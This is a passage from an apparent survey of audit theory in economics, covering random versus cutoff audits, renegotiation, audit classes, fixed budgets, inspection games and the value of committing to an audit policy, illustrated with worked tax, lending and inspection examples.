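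With more realistic numbers, the gain from random audits can almost vanish. Boyd and Smith (1994), in *How Good Are Standard Debt Contracts?*, calibrated a lending model and found that the welfare loss from ruling out random monitoring was "extremely small". They conclude that if a random scheme costs much to run, which they think likely, standard debt will be optimal or very close to it. This is the best evidence here that simple rules are good enough, but it concerns loans. Random selection can save few audits for a lender whose borrowers mostly repay in full, but it might save many more for a tax office that has to check a large share of its returns.

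The gain can also be larger when the principal checks the agent's work instead of his reports. In *Contracts with Inspections*, Ezra, Leonardi and Russo (2024) study an agent who chooses among several hidden actions. In their example, he can make no effort, a partial effort or a full effort, which cost him 0, 0.1 and 0.35 and succeed with probabilities of 10%, 50% and 100%. Success is worth 1 to the principal, who can check for full effort at a cost of 0.1 and refuse to pay if the agent did anything else.

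Without inspections, the principal does best by paying 0.5 for success and keeping the other 0.5. If he always inspects, he can lower the payment to 0.35 and keep 0.55. The article gives his best result with random inspections as 17/28, or about 0.607, from inspecting with probability 3/7 and still paying 0.35. That figure is slightly too high, because under those terms an agent who did nothing would earn 0.02 on average, while one who made a full effort would only cover his costs. Inspecting with probability 1/3 and paying 0.375 removes the incentive to do nothing and leaves the principal with about 0.592.

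That still improves on constant inspection by about 8%. Ezra and colleagues also report that the advantage of random schemes can grow in proportion to the number of actions available to the agent, so it has no general upper limit.

Ezra and colleagues deliberately exclude a scheme that would make inspection almost free. The principal could inspect with a tiny probability and pay the worker only after inspecting, but pay enough to make the work worthwhile on average. Snyder's bound does not prevent this, because a worker who goes unpaid has no hidden income to keep. They consider the scheme useless in practice, since few people would work for a tiny chance of being paid.

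### Renegotiation

The theory so far assumes that the principal and the agent stick to their original agreement. Random audits can make this hard because honest reports reveal so much. In the example with a range of incomes, every honest taxpayer above the lowest income pays a different amount, so the office can tell his income from his payment, and an audit would only confirm it. If an audit costs 5, the office and the taxpayer could agree to skip it and split the 5, and the threat of audits would lose its force.

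Krasa and Villamil (2000), in *Optimal Contracts when Enforcement is a Decision Variable*, built this problem into a model of lending. They found that simple debt is the optimal contract when commitment is limited and the lender decides whether to enforce it, but that random contracts are optimal when both sides can commit to their original plan.

In the model in *Financial Contracts and Enforcement* (Villamil, 2005), the borrower sees his return and decides how much to pay voluntarily. He cannot take the payment back. The lender sees the payment but not the return, revises his view of what the borrower has, and decides whether to go to court. Court is costly for both of them and cannot recover a certain amount that the borrower can hide.

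Before the lender decides whether to go to court, the lender and borrower can change the contract. The borrower can offer a larger payment if the lender promises not to go to court, or to go with a lower probability. Both may prefer this because it saves legal costs. A contract stays unchanged only if neither side could gain from such a change.

Debt survives because it reveals little about the borrower's return. Borrowers who can afford the fixed repayment all pay the same amount, and those in default pay nothing, so the lender learns only whether the return was high enough to cover the repayment.

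With the cutoff of 36.75 from the earlier example, the lender would still go to court without having promised to, because it pays. Borrowers in default have between 20 and 36.75, or about 28.4 on average. If court costs the lender 5 and recovers everything, he can expect to net 23.4. He would therefore turn down an offer of 20, the most that every borrower in default could afford.

Villamil sees this as an answer to Mookherjee and Png's criticism that debt is no longer optimal once random monitoring is possible. This answer holds only if the borrower can hide slightly more than going to court costs him and the lender expects enforcement to bring in more than the lowest possible return. Villamil accepts that the better contract depends on the circumstances. A tax office that the law bars from making private deals is closer to the case where both sides can commit, and random audits keep their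 advantage in that case.

### Disputes and proof

Even a lender who can commit may prefer to avoid random audits if he expects disputes over what an audit found. Duncan and Nolan (2017), in *Disputes, Debt and Equity*, study a risk-averse entrepreneur whose revenue reports may lead to disputes, and find that this prospect favours contracts that limit penalties and avoid random monitoring. These two features probably go together, because rare audits deter only if the penalty is heavy. An honest entrepreneur who might lose a dispute has good reason to fear a heavy penalty.

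The agent also cannot easily tell whether the principal ran the lottery as promised. Strausz (2005), in *Timing of Verification Procedures*, points out that agents and courts may find this hard to verify, and that many real contracts allow checks without saying how often they will happen. Pollrich (2015), in *Mediated Audits*, also considers it extremely difficult to monitor whether a principal is following a random audit policy.

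Suppose the office promises to audit 37.5% of reports of 20 but audits only 30%. Each taxpayer sees only whether he was audited himself, and an outside observer would need about 250 such reports to have a good chance of noticing the shortfall. Under a cutoff rule, a single unaudited report below the cutoff proves that the office broke its promise.

Rebates give the office a stronger motive to cheat. In the example, when the office audits an honest report of 40, it returns the 40 and pays 5 for the audit. If it falsely claims that the taxpayer was not drawn, it keeps 35.5. It therefore gains 40.5 by skipping the audit, compared with 5 under the cutoff rule. The large rebates that make random audits cheap in theory also make it more important that somebody outside the office can check the draw.

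A public draw would help. Snyder's model assumes a public randomizing device whose result both the lender and the borrower can see. Strausz, in *Mitigating Non-Contractibility with Interim Randomization*, shows that a principal who cannot write audits into a contract can reduce the problem by tying the contract to a random signal that appears partway through. A tax office could number its low reports and draw the numbers in public after the filing deadline. Taxpayers would then know which reports it had to audit, but they still could not see how carefully it audited them. Strausz gives such unobservable effort as another reason a principal may be unable to commit to verification.

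## Theory: rules that combine outside signals, cutoffs and lotteries

So far the tax office has dealt with a single audit class and used only the reports to decide whom to audit within it. Outside signals such as occupation can also help it decide where to set a cutoff and where to hold a lottery.

### Audit classes

The idea of setting a separate cutoff for each audit class comes from Scotchmer's *Audit Classes and Tax Enforcement Policy* (1987). McCubbin's *Optimal Tax Enforcement* (2004), a review written at the US Treasury, summarizes the result. To maximize revenue, an office should still audit only the low reports within each class, but it can set higher cutoffs in the richer classes.

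Suppose three waiters earn 20, 40 and 60, and three dentists earn 60, 120 and 180. All six owe tax at 25%. The office knows their occupations and the lowest income in each, and it can carry out two audits. As before, people below a cutoff report honestly and everyone above it reports the cutoff. The table shows what each person pays under three policies that each use both audits.

| Taxpayer | Tax owed | One cutoff at 60 | Waiters 40, dentists 120 | Waiters 20, dentists 180 |
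|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiter earning 20 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Waiter earning 40 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Waiter earning 60 | 15 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Dentist earning 60 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Dentist earning 120 | 30 | 15 | 30 | 30 |
| Dentist earning 180 | 45 | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Total | 120 | 75 | 100 | 105 |

With a single cutoff, the office uses both audits on low-income waiters, and all the dentists pass as people who earn 60. Moving one audit to the dentists raises revenue from 75 to 100.

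With cutoffs of 40 and 120, waiters and dentists each pay 20.8% of their total income as a group. Within each occupation, however, the two lower earners pay the full 25% and the top earner pays 16.7%, which is the regressive bias that Scotchmer emphasized. The waiter who earns 60 also pays less than the dentist who earns 60, because that income is high for a waiter but low for a dentist.

An office that cared only about revenue would use both audits on dentists, as in the last column. Dentists then pay everything they owe, while the best-paid waiter pays only 8.3%. The bias now favours the poorer occupation, though it still favours better-off waiters over worse-off ones.

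In *Tax Evasion, Information Reporting, and the Regressive Bias Prediction*, Boserup and Pinje (2012) looked for this pattern in Denmark's random audits of 10,740 wage earners and 8,890 self-employed people. They put people in the same class if employers and banks reported the same income for them. The bias was regressive within classes, as Scotchmer predicted, but progressive between classes, strongly enough that the regressive bias disappeared in the population as a whole. The audits measured only income that auditors could find, so the result may not hold for work paid in cash.

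Boserup and Pinje conclude that governments should not raise tax rates on the rich to make up for the bias, because a higher rate would not remove the unfairness between an evader and an honest person with the same income. They prefer collecting more information in advance or giving the tax office more money.

Some classes of taxpayers are worth little effort because audits there find too little. McCubbin describes a 1997 model by Inés Macho-Stadler and David Pérez-Castrillo in which the tax office can detect some kinds of income more easily than others. The office spends more on the class whose income is easier to detect, because audits there change what people report. In the other class, a higher cutoff can make some people report less.

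Suppose the tax rate is 25%, the penalty multiple *f* is 4, and an audit finds hidden income only 10% of the time. A taxpayer who earns 50 and reports nothing is sure to be audited, and pays 6.25 on average. If the cutoff is 20, he prefers to avoid the audit by reporting 20 and paying 5. If the office raises the cutoff to 30, avoiding the audit would cost him 7.5, so he reports nothing.

### A budget set from above

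In *Hierarchical Design and Enforcement of Income-Tax Policies*, Sanchez and Sobel (1993) modeled a government that sets tax policy and leaves collection to the IRS, which maximizes revenue within a budget it doesn't choose. They found that when taxpayers are risk neutral, the best audit policy divides reported incomes into at most three groups.

According to McCubbin, the IRS audits the lowest group at the deterrence threshold of 1/(1 + *f*). It audits the middle group less often, and everyone there underreports. It never audits the top group, where people hide the most. Audits of the middle group catch people and bring in penalties, unlike audits under a simple cutoff.

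The IRS can do without the middle group and use a single cutoff if the following expression falls steadily as income *y* rises:

*t*′(*y*) × (1 − *F*(*y*)) / *g*(*y*).

Here *t*′(*y*) is the tax rate on the last unit of income, *F*(*y*) is the share of people who earn less than *y*, and *g*(*y*) measures how many people earn about *y*. If the IRS raises the cutoff slightly, everyone above it pays a little more (the numerator), and the IRS must cover the extra reports that now fall below it (the denominator). The expression therefore measures the revenue from covering one more report.

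If it falls steadily, the IRS should start with the lowest reports and stop when its money runs out. But if many people earn nearly the same amount and a few earn far more, auditing the large group at the full rate may use up the budget before the cutoff rises above their incomes. The IRS may then do better to audit that group at a lower rate, which also makes it riskier for the high earners to report incomes like theirs.

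The government gives the IRS less money than the IRS would like. Suppose incomes are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the tax rate is 25%, an audit probability of 20% deters cheating, and an audit costs 25. With the cutoff at 40, paying for one more audit lets the IRS raise the cutoff enough to collect about 75 more in tax. With the cutoff at 80, one more audit would bring in only 25, just covering its cost, so the IRS wants enough money for a cutoff of 80.

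Taxpayers lose the 75 that the IRS collects, so the country as a whole does not gain the full amount. The audit itself uses up people's time. Suppose the government values money in the treasury at 1.5 times money in private hands. Moving 75 from taxpayers to the treasury is then worth 0.5 × 75, or 37.5, and the audit costs 1.5 × 25, also 37.5. The government therefore stops at a cutoff of 40 and pays for half as many audits as the IRS wants.

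The low cutoff benefits the rich, since someone who earns 100 pays 10 under it and would pay 20 under the IRS's choice. So a government that disliked inequality would have some reason to spend more. Yet McCubbin reports that in 1990 Helmuth Cremer, Maurice Marchand and Pierre Pestieau studied a government that cares about equity and found that it would still choose a lower cutoff than its tax agency would. If the agency sets the cutoff itself, the government may lower the tax rate to make high cutoffs less attractive to the agency.

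### Lotteries for a fixed number of auditors

An agency with a fixed staff also has to deal with a varying number of suspicious reports. Brzustowski and Erlanson consider a principal who can audit up to *k* of *n* agents for free but cannot audit any more. In one of their examples, a regulator gives carbon permits to firms. Every firm wants as many permits as it can get, so high requests are the suspicious ones.

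Under Brzustowski and Erlanson's best rule, a firm that asks for less than its cutoff gets the cutoff amount and no audit. Firms that ask for more enter a pool, and the regulator audits up to *k* of them at random. A firm caught lying gets nothing, and a firm whose request is confirmed gets what it asked for. A firm that isn't drawn gets less than it asked for, so an honest firm in the pool is better off being audited.

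Let *c* be the cutoff, *z* the number of permits a firm in the pool gets without an audit, and *Q* its chance of being drawn. A liar gets *z* with probability 1 − *Q* and otherwise nothing, so the lie is worth (1 − *Q*)*z* on average. Under the best rule every lie is worth the same. If one lie were less attractive than the others, the regulator could save audits on that request or cut its permits by less. Any firm can also get *c* by making a small request, so

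(1 − *Q*) × *z* = *c*, or *Q* = 1 − *c*/*z*.

If the cutoff is 16, a request that brings 32 permits without an audit must have a 50% chance of being audited. A firm that really needs 40 gets 40 if audited and 32 if not, or 36 on average. A firm that falsely claims to need 40 gets only 16 on average.

If fewer than *k* firms ask for more than their cutoffs, some auditors have nothing to do, because checking a smaller request would achieve nothing. With a very large number of firms, chance variation in the number of large requests hardly matters, and the results match those of the older models in which the principal pays for each audit.

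Yim (2009), in *Efficient Committed Budget for Implementing Target Audit Probability for Many Inspectees*, asks how large the audit staff needs to be. Suppose six taxpayers each have a high or a low income, and auditing each low report with a probability of 55% is just enough to deter cheating. The office could decide separately for each low report whether to audit it, but it might then have to audit all six. It could instead audit 55% of the low reports it receives, but it would still need money for four audits in case all six were low.

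Yim shows that two audits are enough. The office audits every low report if it receives one or two. If it receives more, it picks two at random. Yim calls this method bounded simple random sampling. With *L* low reports and a budget of *K* audits, the sampling rate is the smaller of *K*/*L* and 1.

A taxpayer who is thinking of cheating doesn't know how many others will file low reports. He will certainly be audited if at most one other does, but his chance of an audit falls to one in three if they all do. In Yim's example, each of the others files a low report with probability 59%, so his overall chance of an audit is 55%.

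All three methods lead to about 1.95 audits on average, so the saving comes from setting aside less money. An office with money for four audits would leave half of it unused in a typical year, and somebody else could have spent it.

The small budget may fail to deter cheating when taxpayers expect each other to cheat. If everyone with a high income plans to cheat, all six reports will be low and each cheat will face only a 33% risk of an audit. Deterring him takes a 55% risk, so cheating pays and the expectation comes true. With money for four audits, the office could have audited two thirds of the six low reports, which is enough to deter cheating.

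Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, therefore judge a rule by the worst outcome in which no agent could gain by changing his own report. Their agents claim benefits, so high claims are again the suspicious ones. If a claim pays *b* and a false claimant who is audited loses a penalty *d*, lying is worth *b* − *pd* on average. The principal can make every lie worth the same amount *u* by auditing each claim with probability

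*p* = (*b* − *u*) / *d*.

The principal does not audit claims that pay less than *u*. People entitled to more than *u* tell the truth and those entitled to less than *u* lie, so he chooses how much lying to accept when he chooses *u*.

Suppose benefits are 10, 20, 40 or 80, and a liar who is caught repays twice the benefit. Fifty people are entitled to 10, and a hundred people to each of the other amounts. To make everyone honest, the agency sets *u* just below 10 and audits 25% of claims for 20, 37.5% of claims for 40 and 43.75% of claims for 80, or about 106 audits in total.

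If the agency sets *u* just below 20 instead, the fifty people with the lowest entitlement will lie, but it will need only about 63 audits for the other claims. It overpays by 500 and saves about 44 audits, which is worthwhile if an audit costs more than 11.4.

It also matters to the agency which lie the fifty tell. After penalties, a false claim for 80 costs the agency no more in benefits, on average, than a false claim for 20, but the agency has to audit many claims for 80 and almost none for 20. It can steer the liars to 20 by auditing the higher claims very slightly more than the formula requires.

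If an audit rule made all lies exactly equally attractive, liars might choose the one that was worst for the agency. Das and colleagues show that an exactly optimal rule may therefore not exist, although their algorithm can get as close to the best result as the agency likes. They also find that, under certain conditions, an agency facing a very large number of agents can publish fixed audit rates in advance, because it gains nothing by waiting to see the claims.

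### Audits that depend on the past

An office can also use a taxpayer's history as a signal. McCubbin describes a 1984 scheme by Joseph Greenberg that sorts taxpayers into three groups by their audit record. Taxpayers caught cheating in the first group move to the second. If an audit there finds them honest, they return to the first group. If it catches them cheating again, they move to the third, where the office audits them every year forever.

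Suppose an audit rate of 20% would deter cheating in a single year, and the office wants no more than 5% of taxpayers to cheat. It puts 5% of taxpayers in the first group and audits 10% of them each year, and it audits about 0.5% of the second group. Only people in the first group cheat, because those in the second do not dare to, and nobody ever enters the third. In total, the office audits only 1% of taxpayers a year.

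The result depends on taxpayers being extremely patient. At these rates, a cheat in the second group would go about 190 years between audits, so the threat of the third group would deter hardly anyone. Greenberg noted another weakness. If all taxpayers agreed to cheat, they would all end up in the third group, and the office could not audit them all.

A long series of low reports can itself be a reason for an audit. *Optimal auditing and insurance in a dynamic model of tax compliance* (Ravikumar and Zhang, 2012) considers a taxpayer who starts with a low income and moves permanently to a high one at some random time. He may be tempted to hide the change. An unemployed person who finds a job and continues to claim benefits is in a similar position.

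The office can discourage delay without audits by treating people less generously the longer they report a low income. This also hurts people whose income really is low, and the harm grows with time. An audit lets the office undo that harm for those who have been honest. Since the benefit of an audit grows with time and its cost does not, the office should wait before auditing.

The best policy therefore runs in cycles. The office guarantees not to audit the taxpayer until he has reported a low income for a certain length of time. After that, it may audit him at any moment. Once an audit confirms his low income, a new audit-free period begins. Taxpayers need not be tempted to cheat during these periods, because the worsening treatment still makes delay unattractive.

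Ravikumar and Zhang assume that audits sometimes wrongly classify a poor person as rich, who is then punished and stays in the pool for random audits. They also allow unlimited penalties, so if audits were always accurate, the office could get the best possible result at no cost. Their cycles are therefore a remedy for unreliable audits, and Ravikumar and Zhang have not shown that the same cycles are best under limited liability.

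*Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) studies a planner who repeatedly awards something to whichever agent reports the greatest need. The planner can't charge money or take an award back, but he can audit the winner and treat liars worse in later rounds. If he audits every winner with the same probability, he can reduce bad awards only by auditing more. If he adapts his audits to what happened in earlier rounds, the total loss from bad awards stays bounded however long the process continues. The number of audits then grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from 1,000 rounds to a million would roughly double it.

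### What decides the mix

Outside signals are useful only if agents can't easily change them. If the best-paid dentist in the table could call himself a waiter, his tax would fall from 45 to 5. Reports from employers are harder to alter, because the employer would have to take part in the lie.

Many signals lie between these extremes. Zilberman (2011), in *Audits or Distortions*, studies business owners who can hide profits but not the number of people they employ. An owner who wants to look less successful must employ fewer workers, which reduces his output. This loss helps deter the ablest owners from posing as less able ones, and under the best rule the office does not audit the ablest at all. Among less able owners, the audit probability may rise with ability, the opposite of what happens when the office looks only at reported profits.

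Zilberman calculates that the rule would increase net revenue from US sole proprietors outside farming by at least 59%. Part of that increase would come from giving firms a reason to stay small, so the benefit to the country as a whole would be smaller than the gain in revenue.

The budget determines how many classes the office audits at all. In the example with waiters and dentists, the office collects 60 without audits. The first two audits, both of dentists, add 30 and 15, and the next two, both of waiters, add 10 and 5. If an audit costs 12, the office should not audit waiters. A lottery becomes useful when a class is worth auditing but produces more suspicious reports than the staff can check.

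When the principal checks the same agent repeatedly, the best timing depends on how much he values the information from each check. In a 2020 model, Felipe Varas, Iván Marinovic and Andrzej Skrzypacz studied a regulator who inspects a firm's quality. If inspections serve only to make the firm work hard, they should come at random with a constant probability, because a firm that knows the next date can relax after each visit. If the regulator also values the information, scheduled inspections become more attractive, because what he learned at the last visit gradually goes out of date, and the best policy may combine scheduled and random inspections.

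Ian Ball and Jan Knoepfle (2023) consider a project that can end in a breakthrough or a breakdown. They find that inspections should be random if the agent's work mainly prevents breakdowns, and periodic if it mainly produces breakthroughs.

For example, suppose a project survives each month with probability 90% if the agent works and 50% if he is idle, and an inspection reveals any idleness since the last one. If the principal inspects every four months, an agent who stops working just after an inspection has only a 6% chance of being caught, because the project will probably fail first. Inspecting at random, with a probability of 21% each month, would cost the same on average and catch him 17% of the time.

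Now suppose the project ends each month with probability 50% if the agent works and 10% if he is idle. A fixed inspection after four months catches an idle agent 66% of the time, because his project will probably still be running. Random inspections with the same average cost would catch him only 37.5% of the time, because a principal who inspects early often spends the money on a diligent agent who was about to finish.

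## Theory: what changes when the auditor cannot commit in advance

The audit rules described so far work only if the principal carries them out. As the cutoff rule showed, he is tempted to skip audits when he expects to find nothing, and agents who foresee this will cheat. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, because the plan that was best before the reports arrived is no longer best afterwards.

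### An inspection game

In an inspection game, an auditor chooses whether to audit and an agent chooses whether to cheat, each without knowing the other's choice. Suppose the agent gains 10 from undetected cheating and loses 40 if the auditor catches him. An audit costs the auditor 5. He loses 50 if he misses cheating, but cheating that he detects does him no harm.

| | Agent is honest | Agent cheats |
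|---|---|---|
| Auditor checks | Auditor pays 5, agent gets 0 | Auditor pays 5, agent loses 40 |
| Auditor does not check | Auditor pays 0, agent gets 0 | Auditor loses 50, agent gains 10 |

If the agent were sure to be honest, the auditor would never check. But if the auditor never checked, the agent would cheat, and the auditor would then want to check. In the only stable outcome, both sides act unpredictably. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour.

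The agent will sometimes cheat and sometimes be honest only if both are worth the same to him. With the gain and loss from the first section, that happens at an audit probability of 20%. The auditor will sometimes check and sometimes skip the check only if both cost him the same. A check costs 5, and skipping one costs 50 times the probability of cheating, so that probability must be 10%.

The auditor's expected cost is 5 per case. He audits a fifth of cases, which costs an average of 1 per case, and misses cheating in 8% of cases, which causes an average harm of 4 per case.

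If the auditor can commit in advance to checking slightly more than 20% of cases, cheating loses money on average, so the agent stops and the auditor's cost falls to just over 1. The auditor checks hardly any more cases than before, but he keeps checking even when there is no cheating to find. The agent is no worse off, because cheating gave him no average gain at the 20% audit rate.

When the auditor cannot commit in advance, a higher penalty reduces auditing but not cheating. If the agent's loss when caught rises from 40 to 90, the audit probability that makes him indifferent to cheating halves to 10%, and the auditor audits at that rate. Cheating stays at 10% because its rate depends only on the auditor's own costs. Undetected cheating rises from 8% to 9% of cases, and the auditor's total cost remains 5. If he could commit, the higher penalty would cut his cost from 1 to 0.5.

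If the auditor cannot commit in advance, reducing cheating requires changing what the auditor gains from a check. If an audit cost 2.5 instead of 5, auditing would be worthwhile at a cheating rate of 5%, so cheating would halve while the audit rate stayed at 20%.

### Inspector leadership

The idea that an inspector gains by announcing his audit rate is older than the tax models. *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game* (Maschler, 1966) considers a player who has promised to perform a duty and an inspector who may occasionally check whether he has. The inspector can announce his inspection probabilities in advance. The other player cannot respond with a threat, because he cannot openly say that he will break his promise.

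*Inspection Games*, a survey by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), uses the term "leadership" for cases where the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, by Avenhaus and Okada (1992), applies leadership to safeguards inspections that can raise false alarms. The inspector tells the inspectee the procedures beforehand, and under reasonable assumptions the inspectee then obeys the rules.

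The agent in the example is indifferent at an audit rate of exactly 20%, but the leadership game has an equilibrium only if he complies at that rate. If he cheated, the auditor would do better to announce 20.1%, which stops the cheating at a cost of 1.005. Announcing 20.01% would stop it at a lower cost, and a rate still closer to 20% would always cost less, so the auditor would have no best announcement. In practice, an auditor can announce 21%, at a cost of 1.05.

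In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) prove that in a broad class of two-player games, the player who commits first, here the inspector, gets at least as much as he would in any equilibrium without commitment. When the original game has a single equilibrium, this is because the inspector could always announce the strategy he would have used there.

Committing in advance helps the inspector less when the inspectee can see that the inspections have run out. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) models an inspector who spreads a fixed number of visits over a longer series of periods, and an inspectee who can count them. If the inspector commits to his schedule, the inspectee obeys the rules as long as any visits remain.

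Suppose there is one visit in five months, and a violation again brings the inspectee 10 if it is missed and costs 40 if it is caught. Von Stengel's formula gives a 1/9 probability of a visit in the first month. If the visit has not yet happened, the probability rises to 1/8 in the second month, 1/7 in the third and 1/6 in the fourth. Each of the first four months therefore has an overall probability of 1/9, and the last month has the remaining 5/9. This leaves a 4/9 probability that the visit comes before the last month, and the inspectee can then safely break the rules afterwards.

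If the person being inspected could not tell whether the visit had taken place, the inspector could pick one of the five months at random. Each month would then carry a 20% risk of inspection, just enough to deter him in every month.

Letting the offender move first may also have advantages. Leshem and Tabbach (2012), in *Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games*, study offences such as theft and pollution. In their model, the authority can see how much harm was done before it decides how hard to investigate, and catching the offender undoes some of that harm. They compare waiting with committing in advance to the same level of investigation for every offence, large or small.

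Suppose a thief can steal 10 or 100. An investigation costs the police 20 and always recovers the money. If the police decide after the theft whether to investigate, they will investigate a theft of 100 but not one of 10. The thief knows this and steals 10, so the police lose 10. If they instead commit to a chance of investigation before the theft, they must pay for investigators in advance. With a fine of four times the amount stolen, a 20% chance of investigation deters both thefts and costs 4. With no fine, they would need to investigate with certainty, which costs 20. In this example, commitment is better only if the fine is larger than the amount stolen.

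This matches Leshem and Tabbach's finding that an authority should not commit when sanctions are low enough. They also dispute the claim that only an inspector can lead because nobody can credibly announce a crime. They argue that an offender can lead without announcing anything if his offence is visible and he cannot undo it. Their argument is hard to apply to tax returns, since the office cannot see how much a taxpayer has hidden until it audits him. It also applies only to crude commitments, because police who could promise to investigate large and small thefts with different probabilities would do at least as well by committing first.

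### Tax offices that audit for revenue

In their 1986 article, Graetz and colleagues drop the assumption that the IRS can commit to an audit policy in advance. Taxpayers report first, and the IRS then chooses the audits that bring in the most money after costs. Incomes are either high or low. Some taxpayers are "habitual compliers", who always report truthfully, and the rest are strategic.

In the earlier example, 500 poor taxpayers earn 20 and owe 20, 500 rich taxpayers earn 100 and owe 50, and an audit costs 5. A rich taxpayer who reports 20 and is audited pays the 50 he owes plus a fine of 50. He is indifferent between reporting honestly and reporting 20 when the audit probability is 37.5%, the same as under commitment.

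An audit that exposes a cheat brings in an extra 80, so audits break even when 6.25% of low reports are false. This happens when about 33 of the 500 rich taxpayers cheat. The IRS then receives 533 low reports and audits 200 of them. When the IRS could commit in advance, nobody cheated and 188 audits were enough.

The formula for the probability that a strategic taxpayer with a high income cheats is

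*α* = (1 − *q*)*c* / [*sq*(*T*<sub>H</sub> + *F* − *T*<sub>L</sub> − *c*)],

where *q* is the share of taxpayers with high incomes, *s* the share who are strategic, *c* the cost of an audit, *F* the fine, and *T*<sub>H</sub> and *T*<sub>L</sub> the taxes on high and low incomes. If the formula gives more than 1, audits never pay, and every strategic taxpayer with a high income cheats.

In this model, if 400 of the rich taxpayers became habitually honest, each of the other 100 would cheat more often, and the number of cheats would remain 33. Louis Wilde concluded in Caltech's article that television campaigns telling people to be good citizens might be entirely misguided. The number of cheats would fall only if so few strategic taxpayers were left that audits no longer paid for themselves.

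Raising the cost of an audit increases the number of audits. If the cost doubled to 10, the IRS would need more cheats to make auditing worthwhile, and their number would rise to about 71. Each low report would still have a 37.5% chance of being audited, but there would be more low reports, so the number of audits would rise from 200 to 214.

Fines reduce cheating here, unlike in the inspection game, because the IRS keeps the money. If the fine were 20 instead of 50, the IRS would audit more of the low reports (60%) and more of the rich would cheat (about 56). Graetz and colleagues also consider an agency that cares only about how much hidden income it uncovers. With such an agency, the fine still affects the audit rate but not the amount of cheating. So whether higher fines deter cheating may depend on how the agency measures its success.

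An agency with too small a budget can fail to deter any cheating. Suppose the IRS can afford only 150 audits. Even if everyone told the truth, it could audit only 30% of the low reports, which is too few to deter cheating, so all the strategic taxpayers with high incomes cheat. Graetz and colleagues found in their 1984 paper that a binding budget generally has this result. In their 1986 article, they attributed it mostly to the assumption that there are only two income levels, which means people can only comply fully or cheat by a large amount.

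### A smooth decline in audits

Reinganum and Wilde (1984), in *Sequential Equilibrium Detection and Reporting Policies in a Model of Tax Evasion*, allow a range of incomes. The tax office chooses how much effort to put into verifying each report. Within an audit class, this effort falls as reported income rises, and taxpayers with higher incomes understate them by less. Across classes, however, taxpayers with better opportunities to earn a high income understate by more, and the office puts more effort into verifying their reports.

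A simpler version with a fixed cost per audit shows why the audit rate has to vary with reported income. Suppose incomes are spread evenly between 20 and 100, the tax rate is 25%, the penalty is four times the evaded tax, and an audit costs 5. In equilibrium, every taxpayer hides exactly 4, so an audit recovers 1 in tax and 4 in penalties, which equals its cost. The office can infer that someone who reports 56 earned 60, but it gains nothing by auditing that person.

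The taxpayer must also want to hide 4 and no more. At a constant audit probability of 20%, hiding one more unit would neither gain nor lose him anything. The office therefore audits the report *y* with probability

*p*(*y*) = 0.2 × (1 − *e*<sup>−(96 − *y*)/4</sup>).

The audit probability is zero for a report of 96, the highest anyone makes. It rises to 12.6% for a report of 92, 17.3% for 88 and 19.6% for 80, and is very close to 20% for low reports. Since the probability is a little below 20%, hiding income is attractive. But each further unit a taxpayer hides raises his risk of an audit, and beyond 4 units the added risk outweighs the gain.

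With commitment, the office's best single cutoff in the same example is 96. It audits 20% of the reports below that figure, and everyone with income below 96 reports honestly. The two rules are similar except near the top, where the audit rate falls gradually without commitment but drops abruptly at the cutoff with it. Both rules audit 19% of all taxpayers. After audit costs, the office keeps 14.00 per taxpayer without commitment and about 14.03 with it.

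Commitment ends nearly all the cheating in this example but hardly improves the budget, because a cheat who is nearly indifferent to cheating already pays the office about what he owes on average, once penalties are counted. In the inspection game, the auditor received nothing from the penalty, so nothing offset the cheating he missed, and commitment cut his cost by four fifths. The ability to commit is therefore most valuable when undetected cheating does damage that fines cannot repair, as with the theft of nuclear material.

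Evidence from Italy also points to a small gain in tax collection. In *Decentralized Deterrence, with an Application to Labor Tax Auditing*, Di Porto, Persico and Sahuguet (2012) fitted a model without commitment to the audits of INPS, the agency that checks whether Italian firms have paid their labour taxes. When they simulated a switch to a committed policy, under which firms reporting less than a threshold are audited with high probability and other firms are not audited, revenue rose by about 5%. They estimate that INPS already collects more than 80% of the most it could raise, which leaves little room for improvement. The 5% figure depends on the model's estimate of how much firms hide, since INPS did not choose the audited firms at random.

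### Audits when the principal also buys something

A principal who buys goods can change the order size as well as the audit rate. Suppose a supplier's cost is either 1 or 2 per unit, and the buyer pays whatever cost the supplier claims. A low-cost supplier who claims 2 gains 1 on each unit. If an audit exposes him, he repays the overcharge to the buyer and pays a fine of 40 to the state. The audit costs the buyer 5.

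An audit probability of 20% deters the lie for an order of 10 units. An order of 20 units doubles the temptation, so the probability must rise to 33%. Because smaller orders need fewer audits, a buyer who can commit in advance has a reason to order less from suppliers who claim high costs.

A buyer who cannot commit to audits in advance has a reason to order more instead. An audit costs 5, so he audits only if he expects to recover at least that much. With orders of 10 units, at least half of all high-cost claims must be false. With orders of 20, a quarter is enough, because each audit of a liar recovers twice as much. Larger orders therefore lead to more auditing and fewer lies, although the buyer may have little use for the extra goods.

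Fahad Khalil analysed auditing without commitment in a setting of this kind in 1997. According to Pollrich, he showed that it may be best to let the agent choose at random among the contracts on offer. This offer leaves room for some lying, because the principal would never audit if the agent never lied.

### Ways to make the promise binding

A government can hand the audits to an agency that wants to carry them out. If the government pays 4.5 of the 5 that each audit costs in the inspection game, the agency bears only 0.5 and finds auditing worthwhile at a cheating rate of 1%. The total cost, including the subsidy, is 1.4 per case, compared with 5 without commitment and 1 with it. Hiring auditors on fixed salaries has a similar effect, because skipping an audit then saves almost nothing.

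The subsidy must not be too large. If the government paid the agency 6 for every audit, the agency would audit everyone, and the real cost would return to 5 per case. The government must also be unable to withdraw the subsidy once people have become honest, or it will face the same temptation as the original auditor.

In the 1980s, Nahum Melumad and Dilip Mookherjee worked out how a government should pay an auditor it delegates audits to. As Di Porto and colleagues point out, a single auditor has a visible effect on the overall result, so his pay can depend on that result. If his salary rises with the total tax people report, he has a reason to keep doing audits that find nothing.

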